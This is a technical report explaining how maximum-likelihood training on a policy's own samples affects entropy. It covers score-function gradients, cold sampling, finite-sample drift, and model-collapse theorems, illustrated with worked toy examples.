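# Entropy minimisation as an effect of maximum-likelihood imitation on self-generated data

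## Policies, likelihood and entropy

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in a given situation. Maximum-likelihood imitation trains a policy by making the actions in a record of behaviour more probable. The record usually comes from someone other than the learner. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) surveys methods by which a learner reproduces an expert's behaviour. One early success it describes is ALVINN, a small neural network from 1988 that learned to drive a vehicle from camera images.

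Maximum-likelihood imitation does not require an outside expert. A policy can imitate actions it sampled itself, and it often becomes more deterministic as a result. Its probability concentrates on fewer actions, so its entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, falls even though the training objective contains no entropy term.

### The training loop

The procedure has four steps:

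1. A policy acts, sampling each action from its own probabilities.
2. A program records every situation together with the action.
3. A training algorithm adjusts the policy so that the recorded actions become more likely.
4. The adjusted policy acts in its turn, and the loop repeats.

The generator is the policy that produces the record, and the learner is the policy being trained. They may share weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or the generator may be a copy of the learner from a few updates earlier.

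Language models are the clearest example. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answer 3,000 general-knowledge questions. They fine-tuned it on its own answers, right or wrong, then asked the fine-tuned model the same questions, for five rounds in all. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Model Can Help Itself*, run a similar loop on mathematics problems, normally with one answer per problem and no check on correctness. In their main recipe, the model takes two update steps on each batch before generating the next. Other loops filter the model's outputs before training on them. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes systems in which a model generates several candidates and trains only on those that pass a test. The test may be a correct final answer, agreement with the majority, or the model's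 own judgement.

Agents that learn by trial and reward can also imitate their own past behaviour. The agent in *Self-Imitation Learning* (2018) imitates a stored action only if the total reward that followed exceeded the agent's estimate for that situation. *Match or Replay* (2026) keeps the highest-reward trajectories so far and mixes them into the training data as if the current policy had just produced them. For language models that use tools, *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) reports that plain replay made the model overfit the few successes in its store, and its entropy collapsed.

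Robots are a mixed case because people supply part of the data. In *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022), a robot works while a human operator watches and takes over when something is about to go wrong. The data include human demonstrations, human interventions and the robot's own actions. Each round fits a new policy to the accumulated data, with extra weight on the interventions. *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026) lists the same three kinds of data.

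Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) go further in *Training in Deployment* and retrain the robot while it is still working. They label each stretch of 50 actions as human or policy and leave out any stretch that mixes the two. They also balance the two kinds in training so that the robot's own actions do not dominate the scarcer human ones. Their objective is flow matching, a squared-error loss for learning to turn random noise into actions. This is not a log-likelihood, so the algebra below applies to their method only by analogy.

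### Logits, softmax and temperature

The notation π(a|s) means the probability of action a in state s under policy π. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. A policy is deterministic if one action in each state has probability one.

Neural networks with a finite set of actions do not usually produce these probabilities directly. They output one unrestricted number per action, the logit z, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

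π(a|s) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions, left and right, with logits 1.386 and 0. The exponentials are about 4 and 1, so the policy goes left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. The rest of this section uses this toy policy, with figures calculated for this report rather than measured.

Temperature is a number T that divides every logit before the softmax. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to one. The toy policy goes left with probability 0.94 at T = 0.5 and 0.67 at T = 2, and as T approaches zero, that probability approaches 1. Every positive temperature keeps the actions in the same order of probability. The sampling temperature is the T used when the generator produces its data. It can differ from the T used when the learner fits those data.

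### Negative log-likelihood and entropy

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a recorded action is −log π(a|s), measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Less probable actions have a higher NLL: under the toy policy, left has an NLL of 0.223 nats and right has 1.609. A record of ten actions with eight lefts has an average NLL of 0.500, and one with seven lefts has 0.639. Minimising the average NLL over a dataset maximises the likelihood of the data. This is the standard objective of behavioural cloning, the direct form of imitation in which a learner fits actions to states.

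The NLL of a language model's answer is the sum of its tokens' NLLs, because the tokens' probabilities multiply, so small uncertainties at each step compound. For example, a model that assigns probability 0.95 to its most likely token at each of 32 steps will sample the most likely token every time in only about 19% of answers.

Entropy is the NLL that a policy should expect on its own actions:

H(π(·|s)) = −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s)

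The toy policy has an entropy of 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.500 nats. A deterministic policy has zero entropy, and an even choice between two actions has 0.693 nats, the maximum for two actions. Each state has its own entropy, so a single figure for the whole policy has to be an average over the states it visits, called the conditional action entropy. Sumit and colleagues track it as the mean entropy per token on the answers that their model generates. At the start of their loop it was 0.293 nats, the same as a two-way choice at odds of about 91 to 9, though such an average can combine many near-certain tokens with a few highly uncertain ones.

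With continuous actions, such as a robot's joint angles, an integral replaces the sum. Osa and colleagues show that minimising squared error amounts to maximising likelihood under a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. If the designer fixes the width of that Gaussian, fitting cannot change its entropy. Entropy minimisation can therefore occur only in a policy with an adjustable spread.

Whether low entropy is good depends partly on how many attempts the user allows. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample is independently correct with probability 0.2, then Pass@1 is 0.2 and Pass@8 is 1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.83. A deterministic policy gives the same answer k times, so its Pass@k equals its Pass@1.

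Real models fall in between. Before any self-training, Li and colleagues measured a Pass@1 of 22.7% and a Pass@32 of 61.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged over six mathematical benchmarks. If the model had a 22.7% chance of solving each question, 32 independent tries would have solved nearly all of them. Pass@32 is lower because the model rarely or never gets some questions right. Li and colleagues also found that low temperatures favour Pass@1 and moderate temperatures favour Pass@32, so the best amount of entropy differs between the two scores.

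### Cross-entropy and what imitation copies

Let q be the distribution of actions in the data for some state. Before training, q and π will generally differ, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures by how much:

KL(q‖π) = Σ_a q(a) log( q(a) / π(a) )

The divergence KL(q‖π) is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. If the data contain left and right equally often, the divergence from the toy policy is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.2) = 0.223 nats. The order of the arguments matters, since KL(π‖q) for the same pair is 0.193 nats.

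The expected NLL of π on data from q is −Σ q(a) log π(a), which also goes by the name of cross-entropy. To split it up, replace log π(a) with log q(a) − log(q(a)/π(a)):

−Σ q(a) log π(a) = −Σ q(a) log q(a) + Σ q(a) log( q(a)/π(a) ) = H(q) + KL(q‖π)

For the even-handed data and the toy policy, the cross-entropy is 0.916 nats, the sum of 0.693 nats of entropy and 0.223 nats of divergence. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) gives the same identity for whole policies, with both terms averaged over the states the expert visits.

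H(q) does not depend on π, so training can reduce only the KL term. The lowest attainable loss is therefore H(q), which is above zero whenever the data are random. With unlimited data and a flexible enough learner, the loss reaches this minimum when π = q. The learner then has the same probabilities as the demonstrator, and so the same entropy.

Maximum-likelihood fitting can raise or lower a policy's entropy. In the toy example, entropy rises from 0.500 to 0.693 nats when the policy is fitted to the evenly split data, and falls to 0.199 nats when it is fitted to a demonstrator who goes left 95% of the time. The objective moves the policy towards the spread of the data and does not in itself favour sharp policies.

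The clone learns the spread of the data as a whole. *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles* (2020) considers data pooled from several demonstrators without labels for who did what, and notes that the clone becomes their weighted average. Suppose one demonstrator always goes left, another always goes right, and each supplies half the data. Each has zero entropy, but the clone has 0.693 nats, all of it from their disagreement.

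*Entropy Regularization* (2026) argues that cross-entropy forces a language model to reproduce the quirks of one expert when any correct answer would do, and proposes an extra term that minimises entropy. There would be much less reason to add this term if imitating a fixed expert lowered entropy by itself.

The direction of the divergence does not push the policy towards sharpness either. Maximum likelihood minimises KL(q‖π), where q is the data distribution. Osa and colleagues point out that a learner too simple to match a two-peaked q then spreads over both peaks. A learner that minimised the reverse divergence, KL(π‖q), would settle on a single peak, but they knew of no imitation method that minimised it exactly.

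### When the demonstrator is the policy itself

If the data come from the learner's own current probabilities, then q = π and the KL term in the identity is zero before training begins. The policy already matches the data distribution exactly, so training cannot improve the imitation.

A policy's expected loss on its own samples equals its entropy H(π), which is 0.500 nats for the toy policy. Lowering the entropy does not lower the loss on those samples, because the data stay fixed while the policy changes. If the toy policy raises its probability of left from 0.8 to 0.9 while the data still contain 80% lefts, its entropy drops to 0.325 nats but its loss rises from 0.500 to 0.545. On exact samples from the current policy, training has zero expected gradient, which is the average direction in which it pushes the weights.

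Policies still sharpen in practice. In the standard loop of Sumit and colleagues, the entropy of the model's answers fell from 0.293 to 0.117 nats over four rounds, roughly the change from a two-way choice with probabilities of 91% and 9% to one with 97.5% and 2.5%. Although a policy is already its own best imitation, training on its own actions can change it, depending on how the generator draws the samples, how often the learner reuses them, and whether anything, such as a reward, selects which samples the learner sees.

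## From sampled log-likelihood to entropy

The imitation loss on self-generated data estimates the policy's entropy, because the entropy is the policy's expected NLL on its own actions and the loss is the average NLL of a sample of those actions. This is the basis for the claim that self-imitation minimises entropy. But the claim does not follow, because two quantities can have the same value and different gradients, so an algorithm that reduces the loss may not reduce the entropy.

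### The loss as an estimate of entropy

Suppose a program draws n actions from π in state s and averages their NLLs. Action a turns up with probability π(a|s), so the expected value of the average is

E[ (1/n) Σ_i −log π(a_i|s) ] = −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s) = H(π(·|s))

This holds for any n, even n = 1. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased: individual estimates miss, but the misses average to zero. For the toy policy that goes left with probability 0.8, a single action gives either 0.223 or 1.609 nats and never the true entropy of 0.500. The standard deviation is 0.555 nats for one action and about 0.055 for an average over 100. (All toy-policy figures and small worked examples in this section are again this report's own calculations.)

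Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, define entropy as the expected NLL. Their causal entropy is the expected discounted sum of −log π(a|s) along the policy's own trajectories.

### Why the gradients differ

Training depends on how the loss changes when the parameters change. Write ∇ for the gradient, the list of derivatives with respect to those parameters. A standard training program draws the actions first and differentiates afterwards, treating the recorded actions as constants. The gradient for one action is −∇log π(a|s), and its mean over actions from π is zero:

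Σ_a π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = Σ_a ∇π(a|s) = ∇ Σ_a π(a|s) = ∇1 = 0

The first step uses ∇log π = ∇π/π. The last step works because probabilities sum to one for any parameters. ∇log π is usually called the score, so this is the score identity.

In the toy policy, let z be the logit of left and hold the logit of right at 0. The NLL gradient with respect to z is −0.2 for a recorded left and +0.8 for a recorded right. Lefts are four times as common, but the gradient for each right is four times as large, so the mean gradient is 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.

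The entropy gradient has to allow for the fact that a change in the policy also changes which actions it samples. The product rule gives

∇H = −Σ_a ∇π(a|s) log π(a|s) − Σ_a π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = −E[ log π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) ]

The second sum is zero by the score identity, so the entropy gradient comes entirely from the change in sampling probabilities, which the training program ignores. For the toy policy, this gradient is 0.8 × 0.223 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 1.609 × 0.8 = −0.222. Minimising entropy would therefore raise z and make left still more likely, whereas maximum likelihood on the same samples does not push z in either direction on average.

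Programmers have made this mistake in real training code. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) examines the penalty KL(π‖π_ref), which is meant to keep a language model close to a reference model during reinforcement learning. Many implementations estimate this penalty by the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) on sampled text, then differentiate the estimate. Since π_ref does not depend on the trained parameters, only ∇log π remains, and its mean over samples from π is zero. Entropy is a special case, because the divergence equals log n − H(π) when π_ref is uniform over n actions.

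In their experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems, the faulty penalty gained the least reward for a given divergence, whatever weight they gave it. They also used it alone to try to bring a softmax policy over 100 actions closer to a reference, with four samples per update, but the divergence rose. They attributed this to zero-mean noise moving the parameters at random. A policy can therefore move even when the expected gradient is zero, though the movement has no systematic direction to first order.

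Tang and Munos show that half the squared log-ratio is a biased estimate of the divergence, but its gradient is correct on average. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports the same pair of results. For entropy, the corresponding loss is ½(log π)². Minimising it on the policy's own samples makes every sampled action more likely, just as imitation does, but its expected gradient is E[log π ∇log π] = −∇H, so gradient descent on it *raises* entropy. This happens because the square gives extra weight to improbable actions. In the toy policy, a recorded "right" has about 29 times the effect of a recorded "left" under this loss, which more than makes up for its rarity.

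In language-model training, the score identity applies when the loss sums the NLLs of all the tokens in an answer, but many programs divide by the number of tokens in the batch. Li and colleagues show that the expected gradient can then be nonzero, even if the generator and learner are identical. Their example has a one-token answer with probability p and a two-token answer with probability 1 − p. Dividing by length halves the effect of the longer answer, so the expected update to the short answer's logit is p(1 − p)/2 instead of zero.

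That update is 0.08 at both p = 0.8 and p = 0.2. It sharpens the policy in the first case, but in the second it moves the policy towards an even split and raises its entropy. The bias favours short answers, so its effect on entropy depends on whether short answers are already the likely ones. The bias disappears if all answers have the same length. Li and colleagues do not claim that it explains their results.

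### Where each quantity is lowest

Cross-entropy involves two distributions, one that supplies the actions and one that scores them:

C(b, π) = −Σ_a b(a) log π(a)

Imitation minimises the average of −log π(a) over actions sampled from b. It holds b fixed and changes π, so the minimum is at π = b. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) compares this with holding π fixed and changing the sampling distribution. The minimum is then a deterministic policy that always takes the action π rates most likely, because an average of −log π(a) cannot be lower than its smallest value, and only a sampler that always picks that action attains it.

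Entropy is C(π, π), where the same policy is both sampler and scorer, so its gradient is the sum of their contributions. The scorer contributes zero by the score identity, and the sampler contributes the −0.222 found above. The table compares all three quantities, starting from the toy policy at 0.8.

| New probability of left | Imitation loss on data with 80% lefts | NLL of new policy's actions, scored by the original policy | Entropy of new policy |
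|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.916 | 0.693 |
| 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.90 | 0.545 | 0.362 | 0.325 |
| 0.99 | 0.929 | 0.237 | 0.056 |

All three equal 0.500 nats at the starting point, where the imitation loss is already at its minimum. The other two keep falling as left becomes more certain. Entropy has two minima, at always-left and always-right, and gradient descent approaches the one for whichever action starts out more likely. At exactly 50% the entropy gradient is zero, but entropy is at its maximum there.

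A designer who wants lower entropy can add an explicit entropy term to the objective. The estimator that Belomestny and colleagues analyse allows for such a term, separate from the average NLL.

### Updates that do lower entropy

Some training procedures do descend the entropy gradient, at least approximately, while using the same quantity log π(a|s).

**Log-probability as a reward.** Policy-gradient methods multiply the score of each sampled action by a reward r, so their expected update is E[r ∇log π]. Plain imitation gives every action a reward of 1, so the expected update is zero by the score identity. If the reward is log π(a|s), the expected update becomes E[log π ∇log π] = −∇H, which is a gradient descent step on entropy. In the toy policy, the rewards are −0.223 for left and −1.609 for right, with a mean of −0.500. Left's reward is above the mean, so the expected update raises its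 probability.

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) tries this reward on Qwen2.5-3B, using the log-probability of the whole answer. Accuracy and answer length both dropped sharply. Every extra token adds a negative term to the reward, so the model could raise its reward by writing less. The paper also tests a normalised log-probability on Qwen2.5-1.5B, but this encouraged overlong answers.

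*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) uses confidence, measured by low entropy, as the only reward, and reports gains on mathematics and science questions across several model families. Some of the largest gains came from models that initially scored near zero because they followed instructions poorly, so those gains may reflect better formatting as much as better reasoning. Both papers use entropy or log-probability as the reward itself, so neither is evidence about plain imitation.

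**Differentiating through the sampling.** A program can also let the sampled action vary with the parameters. Suppose a Gaussian policy with mean μ and standard deviation σ computes its action as a = μ + σε, where ε is standard normal noise. Apart from a constant, the NLL of the action is log σ + (a − μ)²/(2σ²). If the program holds a fixed, the derivative with respect to σ is 1/σ − (a − μ)²/σ³, which averages to zero, so the updates leave σ unchanged on average. If the program substitutes the formula for a before differentiating, which is a one-line change in the code, the loss becomes log σ + ε²/2 and the derivative is 1/σ. This is the true entropy gradient, and descending it steadily shrinks σ.

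Tokens are discrete, so a program training a language model cannot differentiate through a sampled token in this way. It can instead compute the next token's entropy exactly by summing over the vocabulary, then differentiate the sum. Tang and Munos point out that this is impossible for whole answers because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length.

**Slightly cold sampling.** Ordinary imitation approximates entropy descent if the generator samples at a temperature just below the learner's. Li and colleagues derive this for a learner at temperature 1. Let p be the learner's distribution and let the generator sample from b(a) = p(a)^(1+ε) / Z, where ε is small and positive and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This is sampling at temperature 1/(1 + ε). Since p^(1+ε) = p exp(ε log p),

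p(a)^(1+ε) = p(a) [1 + ε log p(a)] + O(ε²)

Summing over actions gives Z = 1 + ε E_p[log p] + O(ε²). Dividing by Z,

b(a) − p(a) = ε p(a) [log p(a) − E_p[log p]] + O(ε²)

The derivative of log p(c) with respect to the logit z_a is 1 − p(a) if c = a and −p(a) otherwise. Putting this into the formula for the entropy gradient gives

∂H/∂z_a = −p(a) [log p(a) − E_p[log p]]

and therefore

b − p = −ε ∇_z H(p) + O(ε²)

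The NLL gradient with respect to z_a is p(a) − b(a), so the left-hand side is the direction in which maximum likelihood moves the logits when the data come from b. To first order, one imitation step on samples drawn at a temperature slightly below 1 is an entropy-descent step multiplied by ε.

At ε = 0.1 (a sampling temperature of 0.91), the toy generator goes left with probability 0.821. This is 0.0213 above the original 0.8, while the first-order approximation gives an increase of 0.0222. The approximation becomes less accurate as the temperature falls further below 1. Li and colleagues start at a temperature of 0.9 for seven of their nine models and 0.6 for the other two. At 0.6, the toy generator's probability increases by 0.110, while the approximation gives 0.148. A temperature slightly above 1 makes ε negative, and the same step then raises entropy.

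Imitation and entropy descent agree only in direction. If the cold data stay fixed, imitation stops when the learner matches them, at 0.821 in the toy case, while entropy descent continues towards certainty. For imitation to sharpen the learner further, the updated learner must generate new cold data, as in a repeated loop. The choice of loss also matters in practice, although when Li and colleagues trained with each loss on the same responses, first-attempt accuracy was about the same.

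### Sequences and the states a policy visits

So far the state has been fixed. An agent or language model makes many choices in a row, and each choice affects which states come next. Ho and Ermon derive the entropy gradient for this case:

∇H(π) = E[ ∇log π(a|s) Q_log(s, a) ]

Here Q_log(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of −log π from action a in state s onwards, including a itself. The proof begins with ρ(s, a), the expected discounted number of times the policy visits state s and takes action a. Entropy is the sum of ρ(s, a) × (−log π(a|s)) over all states and actions. The product rule splits its gradient into a term that differentiates ρ and a term that differentiates log π. The log π term is zero in every state by the score identity, which leaves the term for how the policy affects the state-action pairs it visits.

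A small example shows how much later states can matter. Suppose the toy choice between left and right comes first. Left ends the episode, and right leads to one more choice at even odds. Without discounting, total entropy is 0.500 + 0.2 × 0.693 = 0.639 nats. Because going left avoids the second choice, the entropy gradient for the first logit grows in magnitude from −0.222 to −0.333.

If right instead ends the episode and left leads to three more choices at even odds, the gradient becomes +0.111. An algorithm that minimised the entropy of the whole sequence would make the first choice *less* certain, because right leads to a shorter and more predictable future. The same incentive encourages a language model with a log-probability reward to cut its answers short.

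Cold sampling does not reproduce this part of the gradient. At each piece of text the generator produces, the imitation step follows only the next token's entropy gradient, with no term for the effect on later tokens. Tang and Munos find the same omission in token-level versions of the KL penalty. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one, a version that included the effect on later tokens reduced the divergence faster than the best token-level version. The omission mattered less when the two models were close together.

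Such partial updates are, in general, not the gradient of any function. Czarnecki and colleagues prove this in their study of policy distillation, in which a student policy learns to match a teacher's action probabilities, often on trajectories that the student generates. Their result covers updates of the form E_π[∇ℓ(τ)], where τ is a trajectory from the current policy and ℓ is a loss computed along it. If an update is a gradient, its matrix of derivatives must be symmetric, because the order of differentiation does not matter, and for these updates the matrix is usually not symmetric. The only exceptions are losses whose gradient on each trajectory is a multiple of the gradient of that trajectory's probability.

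Plain self-imitation is an exception to the theorem because its loss, −log π(τ), has gradient −∇π(τ)/π(τ). Its expected update is zero everywhere, which is the gradient of a constant. The theorem does cover a case that Czarnecki and colleagues name explicitly, the per-step entropy term common in reinforcement learning, which changes the entropy of each visited state without accounting for the effect on later visits. Slightly cold self-imitation with a generator refreshed at every step follows the same per-step entropy gradient to first order, so in general it does not descend the entropy of the whole sequence or any other single objective.

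Without an objective that always falls, training can cycle. Czarnecki and colleagues construct a seven-state game with two parameters in which a student receives both rewards and a distillation loss. The student uses the same parameter in two states that the teacher can tell apart. Its parameters follow a closed curve and never converge, even with exact expected updates.

Their counterexample needs rewards and shared parameters. Distillation alone converges if the policy has separate parameters for each state and gives every action some probability. They add that researchers often force convergence with a falling learning rate or early stopping, which can mask the problem. Circling is therefore possible for neural networks but is not an established feature of self-imitation loops.

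The fix is to add a reward at each step equal to minus the loss at the next state. Each action is then credited or blamed for the losses that follow it, and the update becomes a true gradient. For entropy, this restores the future terms of Ho and Ermon's Q_log.

### Reading a falling loss

The average NLL of a fresh batch, sampled from a policy at temperature 1 and scored before any update, is an unbiased estimate of the policy's current entropy. When this average falls from batch to batch by more than sampling noise, the policy's entropy has fallen over the states it visits. The drop does not identify its cause, which could be a reward, cold sampling in earlier rounds or random drift. The average also does not measure correctness, since the calculation uses no answer key.

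When the loss falls over repeated passes through one batch, the fall measures how closely the policy has come to fit that batch rather than a drop in entropy, because the actions are no longer fresh samples from the changed policy.

The sampling temperature also affects the loss. If we sample data from the toy policy at temperature 0.5 and score them at temperature 1, the expected loss is 0.305 nats, although the policy's entropy at temperature 1 is still 0.500 nats. Lowering the sampling temperature therefore reduces the loss without any training. Li and colleagues raise the sampling temperature towards 1 during training, which tends to increase the loss even if the policy is becoming sharper.

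Entropy over visited states can also fall because the model visits different states. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* notes that low entropy often goes with repetitive loops, where the text so far makes the next token easy to predict. A model that starts to repeat itself will have a lower loss per token even if its predictions on any given text haven't changed. To separate the two effects, an experimenter can score the old and new policies on the same texts, so that any difference in entropy comes from the policies.

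## Refitting to finite samples

The gradient on a policy's own samples is zero on average, but a training run uses one batch at a time. If each batch contains ten actions from the toy policy, exactly eight of them go left in only 30% of batches. In the rest, the action frequencies differ from the policy's probabilities, and a learner trained to convergence fits those frequencies.

Exact refit is the case in which training continues until the learner reproduces the action frequencies in the data. It is simple enough to solve by hand, whereas a few small gradient steps move the learner only part of the way. (Worked figures without a named source are again this report's own calculations.)

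### One round

Suppose the generator draws n actions in one state from a distribution p over K actions, and action a comes up N_a times. Exact refit sets the new probability to p̂(a) = N_a/n. The expected value of N_a is n p(a), so

E[p̂(a)] = p(a)

No action gains or loses probability on average. Entropy does fall on average, because it is a concave function: the average of several distributions has at least as much entropy as those distributions have on average. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality. The refitted policies average to p, so

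E[H(p̂)] ≤ H(p)

with equality only if p is already deterministic. Take an even choice between two actions and n = 2. Half of all batches contain one of each action and leave the policy as it was. The other half contain the same action twice and make the policy deterministic. The average probability of each action is still 0.5, but the average entropy has halved.

The size of the loss follows from the cross-entropy identity. Before the refit, the loss on the batch is −Σ p̂(a) log p(a), which has expected value H(p). After the refit it is H(p̂). The difference between them is KL(p̂‖p), so

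H(p) − E[H(p̂)] = E[KL(p̂‖p)]

The expected loss of entropy therefore equals the expected fall in training loss, and all of that fall comes from fitting noise. To second order, KL(p̂‖p) is ½ Σ (p̂(a) − p(a))²/p(a). The variance of p̂(a) is p(a)(1 − p(a))/n, so action a contributes (1 − p(a))/(2n), and the sum over actions is

H(p) − E[H(p̂)] ≈ (K − 1)/(2n)

For the toy policy with ten samples, this approximation gives a loss of 0.050 nats. Summing over all eleven possible batches gives an exact loss of 0.057, from 0.500 to 0.443. The approximation is reliable only when every action appears several times in the sample. If the policy goes left with probability 0.99, the exact loss is 0.024 nats, about half the estimate. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and ten samples, the formula gives a loss of thousands of nats, far more than the entropy of any policy over that vocabulary.

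### Repeated rounds

Now let the refitted policy draw the next ten actions, refit to those, and so on. With two actions, p(1 − p) is easier to follow than entropy. It is also zero for a deterministic policy and largest for an even choice. Since E[p̂²] = p² + p(1 − p)/n,

E[p̂(1 − p̂)] = (1 − 1/n) p(1 − p)

With ten samples per round, the expected value of p(1 − p) is multiplied by 0.9 each round. For the toy policy, it falls from 0.16 to 0.056 in ten rounds, 35% of its starting value. Larger samples slow the decline in proportion to their size. Halving the expected value takes six to seven rounds at n = 10, and 693 rounds at n = 1,000.

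Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, prove the same result for any number of actions. They measure entropy by the Gini–Simpson diversity, 1 − Σ p(a)², which is the chance that two independent draws differ. They add that the entropy lost per round has no fixed minimum above zero, because a nearly deterministic policy has almost none left to lose.

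Individual runs differ considerably from the average. If an action appears in none of the n samples, its new probability is zero, and the generator can never draw it again. The toy policy has a 10.7% chance (0.8¹⁰) of losing the action "right" in the first round. After ten rounds, between 22% and 62% of runs still have both actions, so at least 38% are deterministic. These bounds hold because p(1 − p) averages 0.056 across all runs, and it is zero in runs that have lost an action and between 0.09 and 0.25 in the others.

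Every run eventually loses one of the two actions. The average probability of left across runs stays at 0.8, so 80% of runs end at always-left and 20% at always-right, even though right began as the rarer action. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) derives these probabilities from the transition probabilities between rounds.

Entropy therefore falls regardless of which action is better. If left is the better action, one run in five ends up always choosing the worse one. The expected reward of a single choice does not change, because it is a weighted sum of action probabilities, and their averages across runs stay the same. Pass@k falls, however, because extra attempts do not help a deterministic policy. If right is the correct answer, the average Pass@8 drops from 0.83 to 0.2 once drift is complete.

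A small experiment by Zenil and colleagues is consistent with this. They trained predictors to continue sequences generated by short programs. When the training loop used only its own output, accuracy barely changed and was 54% after 14 cycles, even though the predictor agreed perfectly with the data the loop had accepted. A loop with an independent verifier reached 99% accuracy.

### Gaussian policies

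For continuous actions, suppose the policy is a Gaussian whose mean and variance are both adjustable. The maximum-likelihood fit takes the sample mean x̄ and the average squared distance from it:

σ̂² = (1/n) Σ_i (x_i − x̄)²

The sample mean sits closer to the samples than the true mean does, so these distances are slightly too small. On average,

E[σ̂²] = ((n − 1)/n) σ²

With ten samples the factor is 0.9 per round, so the expected variance also falls to 35% of its start in ten rounds.

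Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes this bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but the policy still collapses. Suresh and colleagues prove this for n ≥ 3. The variance after k rounds is the starting variance times k independent random factors, each with mean 1. A product of such factors usually shrinks: an increase by half followed by a decrease by half leaves 0.75. The expected variance stays constant only because a few runs have very large variances. If σ₀ is the initial standard deviation and σ_k the one after k rounds, their bound is

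Pr(σ_k > ε) ≤ (σ₀/ε) exp(−k/(4n − 1))

The number of rounds it takes for σ to become small therefore grows at most in proportion to n. They say that the same bound holds for the maximum-likelihood variance.

The entropy of a Gaussian is log σ plus a constant. At n = 10, it falls by an expected 0.110 nats per round with the maximum-likelihood variance and 0.058 with the corrected one. The expected fall is the same in every round because the change in entropy depends only on the ratio of the new σ to the old one. Unlike the entropy of a discrete policy, which cannot go below zero, a Gaussian's entropy falls without limit.

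The mean drifts too. Each refit moves it by a random amount with variance σ²/n, and as σ shrinks it settles at a different value in each run. If the designer fixes σ, the mean keeps drifting.

### Theorems on collapse

Model collapse is the loss of diversity, or the distortion, that can build up when generative models train on the output of earlier ones. Borkar (2025) proves the most general result in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*. In his setup, each round produces N samples, each drawn from a fixed outside source with probability a and otherwise from the current model. The next model fits these samples exactly. The samples may be items from a finite set, vectors of real numbers, or continuous trajectories.

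If a = 0, the model's distribution converges with probability one to a single point, and which point is random. If a is positive, however small, the distribution keeps fluctuating instead of converging, and its long-run average equals the outside source's distribution.

That average is a poor guide to the model in any given round. If the outside source goes left 80% of the time, a policy that always goes left in 80% of rounds and always goes right in the rest has the correct average but zero entropy in every round. Borkar calls this degraded but correct-on-average behaviour degeneration, to distinguish it from collapse. His proof gives no rates, and he leaves approximate fits to future work.

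Suresh and colleagues calculate how quickly actions disappear under simple distributions. If an action occurs λ times in the original data, it survives k rounds of refitting with probability at least 1 − exp(−λ/k). The number of rounds before an action disappears is roughly proportional to its initial count. An action that occurs 100 times has at least a 63% chance of lasting 100 rounds. For an action that occurs once in a large dataset, their recursion gives a survival chance of about 16% after ten rounds. Rare actions can disappear long before the policy is close to deterministic.

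They also tested this on text, starting from Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and repeatedly fitting n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. In each round they generated a million tokens and measured the share of the original vocabulary that survived. Their proof covers only the unigram model, which ignores context, but the bounds stayed close to the measured survival for longer contexts as well. Collapse to a single word would take on the order of a million rounds at this sample size.

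However, a count of distinct words can understate what a policy has lost, because a word may remain in the vocabulary but vanish from most of the contexts in which the model used to produce it. Conditional action entropy would reflect that loss.

These proofs apply to independent samples and to learners that fit them exactly or almost exactly. Zenil and colleagues say that their result describes neutral resampling and not neural training in general, where regularisation, the state of the optimiser and selective data curation can change the dynamics.

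### Genetic drift and estimation-of-distribution algorithms

Population geneticists call this process the Wright–Fisher model. A gene comes in variants called alleles, and the population holds n copies of the gene. Each copy in the next generation duplicates a randomly chosen copy from the current generation. Alleles correspond to actions, gene copies to samples and generations to rounds. No allele has an advantage, but in a finite population their frequencies change at random (drift) until one allele takes over (fixation).

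*Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) uses this model to analyse image generators that are repeatedly fine-tuned on their own pictures. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) takes the parallel much further and shows that exact refit is the Wright–Fisher process. Heterozygosity, the geneticists' measure of diversity, is the same quantity as Gini–Simpson diversity and shrinks by the same factor of 1 − 1/n. Gilestro compares the effect to rare surnames dying out in small villages. His paper is a preprint, and AI models ran the experiments and wrote the first draft under his direction.

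Estimation-of-distribution algorithms, a family of search methods, are also subject to drift. A simple version searches over strings of bits and stores one probability for each position. It samples a set of strings, keeps the n that score best, and refits each probability to the frequency of ones at that position among those n strings.

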